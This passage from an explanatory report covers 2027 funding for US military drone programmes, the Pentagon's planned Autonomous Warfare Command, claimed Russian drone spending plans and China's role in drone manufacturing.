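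The ordinary budget bills contain much smaller sums. The House committee's version has $1 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion. Neither bill had become law by early December, when the government was running on stopgap funding due to expire on the 11th. Even $1 billion would be more than four times the group's 2026 budget, but $3 billion is less than 6 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. The Senate bill also provides $32 billion for additional defensive interceptors, more than ten times what it adds for the drone group.

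The Pentagon is reorganising before the money arrives. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo two months later scheduled it to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The planners want to name its first permanent commander by 7 January. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command of this kind needs legislation, though according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat a larger French army, although Vincent points out that France later won the war.

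Zelenskyy says Ukraine has obtained internal Russian documents that set out plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. If the average price were $100,000, that would buy 10,000 a month. Russia launched about 3,900 jet drones in October, judging by Ukraine's figures, so the plan would mean a large increase even if some of the money went on factories. Nobody has independently verified the documents, and Zelenskyy has an interest in making the threat look serious to countries that supply his interceptors.

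China publishes no comparable budget. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater vehicles and armed ground robots, but the display didn't show how many exist or how well they work. China's civilian industry may matter more, because Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones and many of the motors, batteries and cameras in other countries' models, including those used by both armies in Ukraine. In a long war, China could increase its own production while cutting off parts to an enemy.
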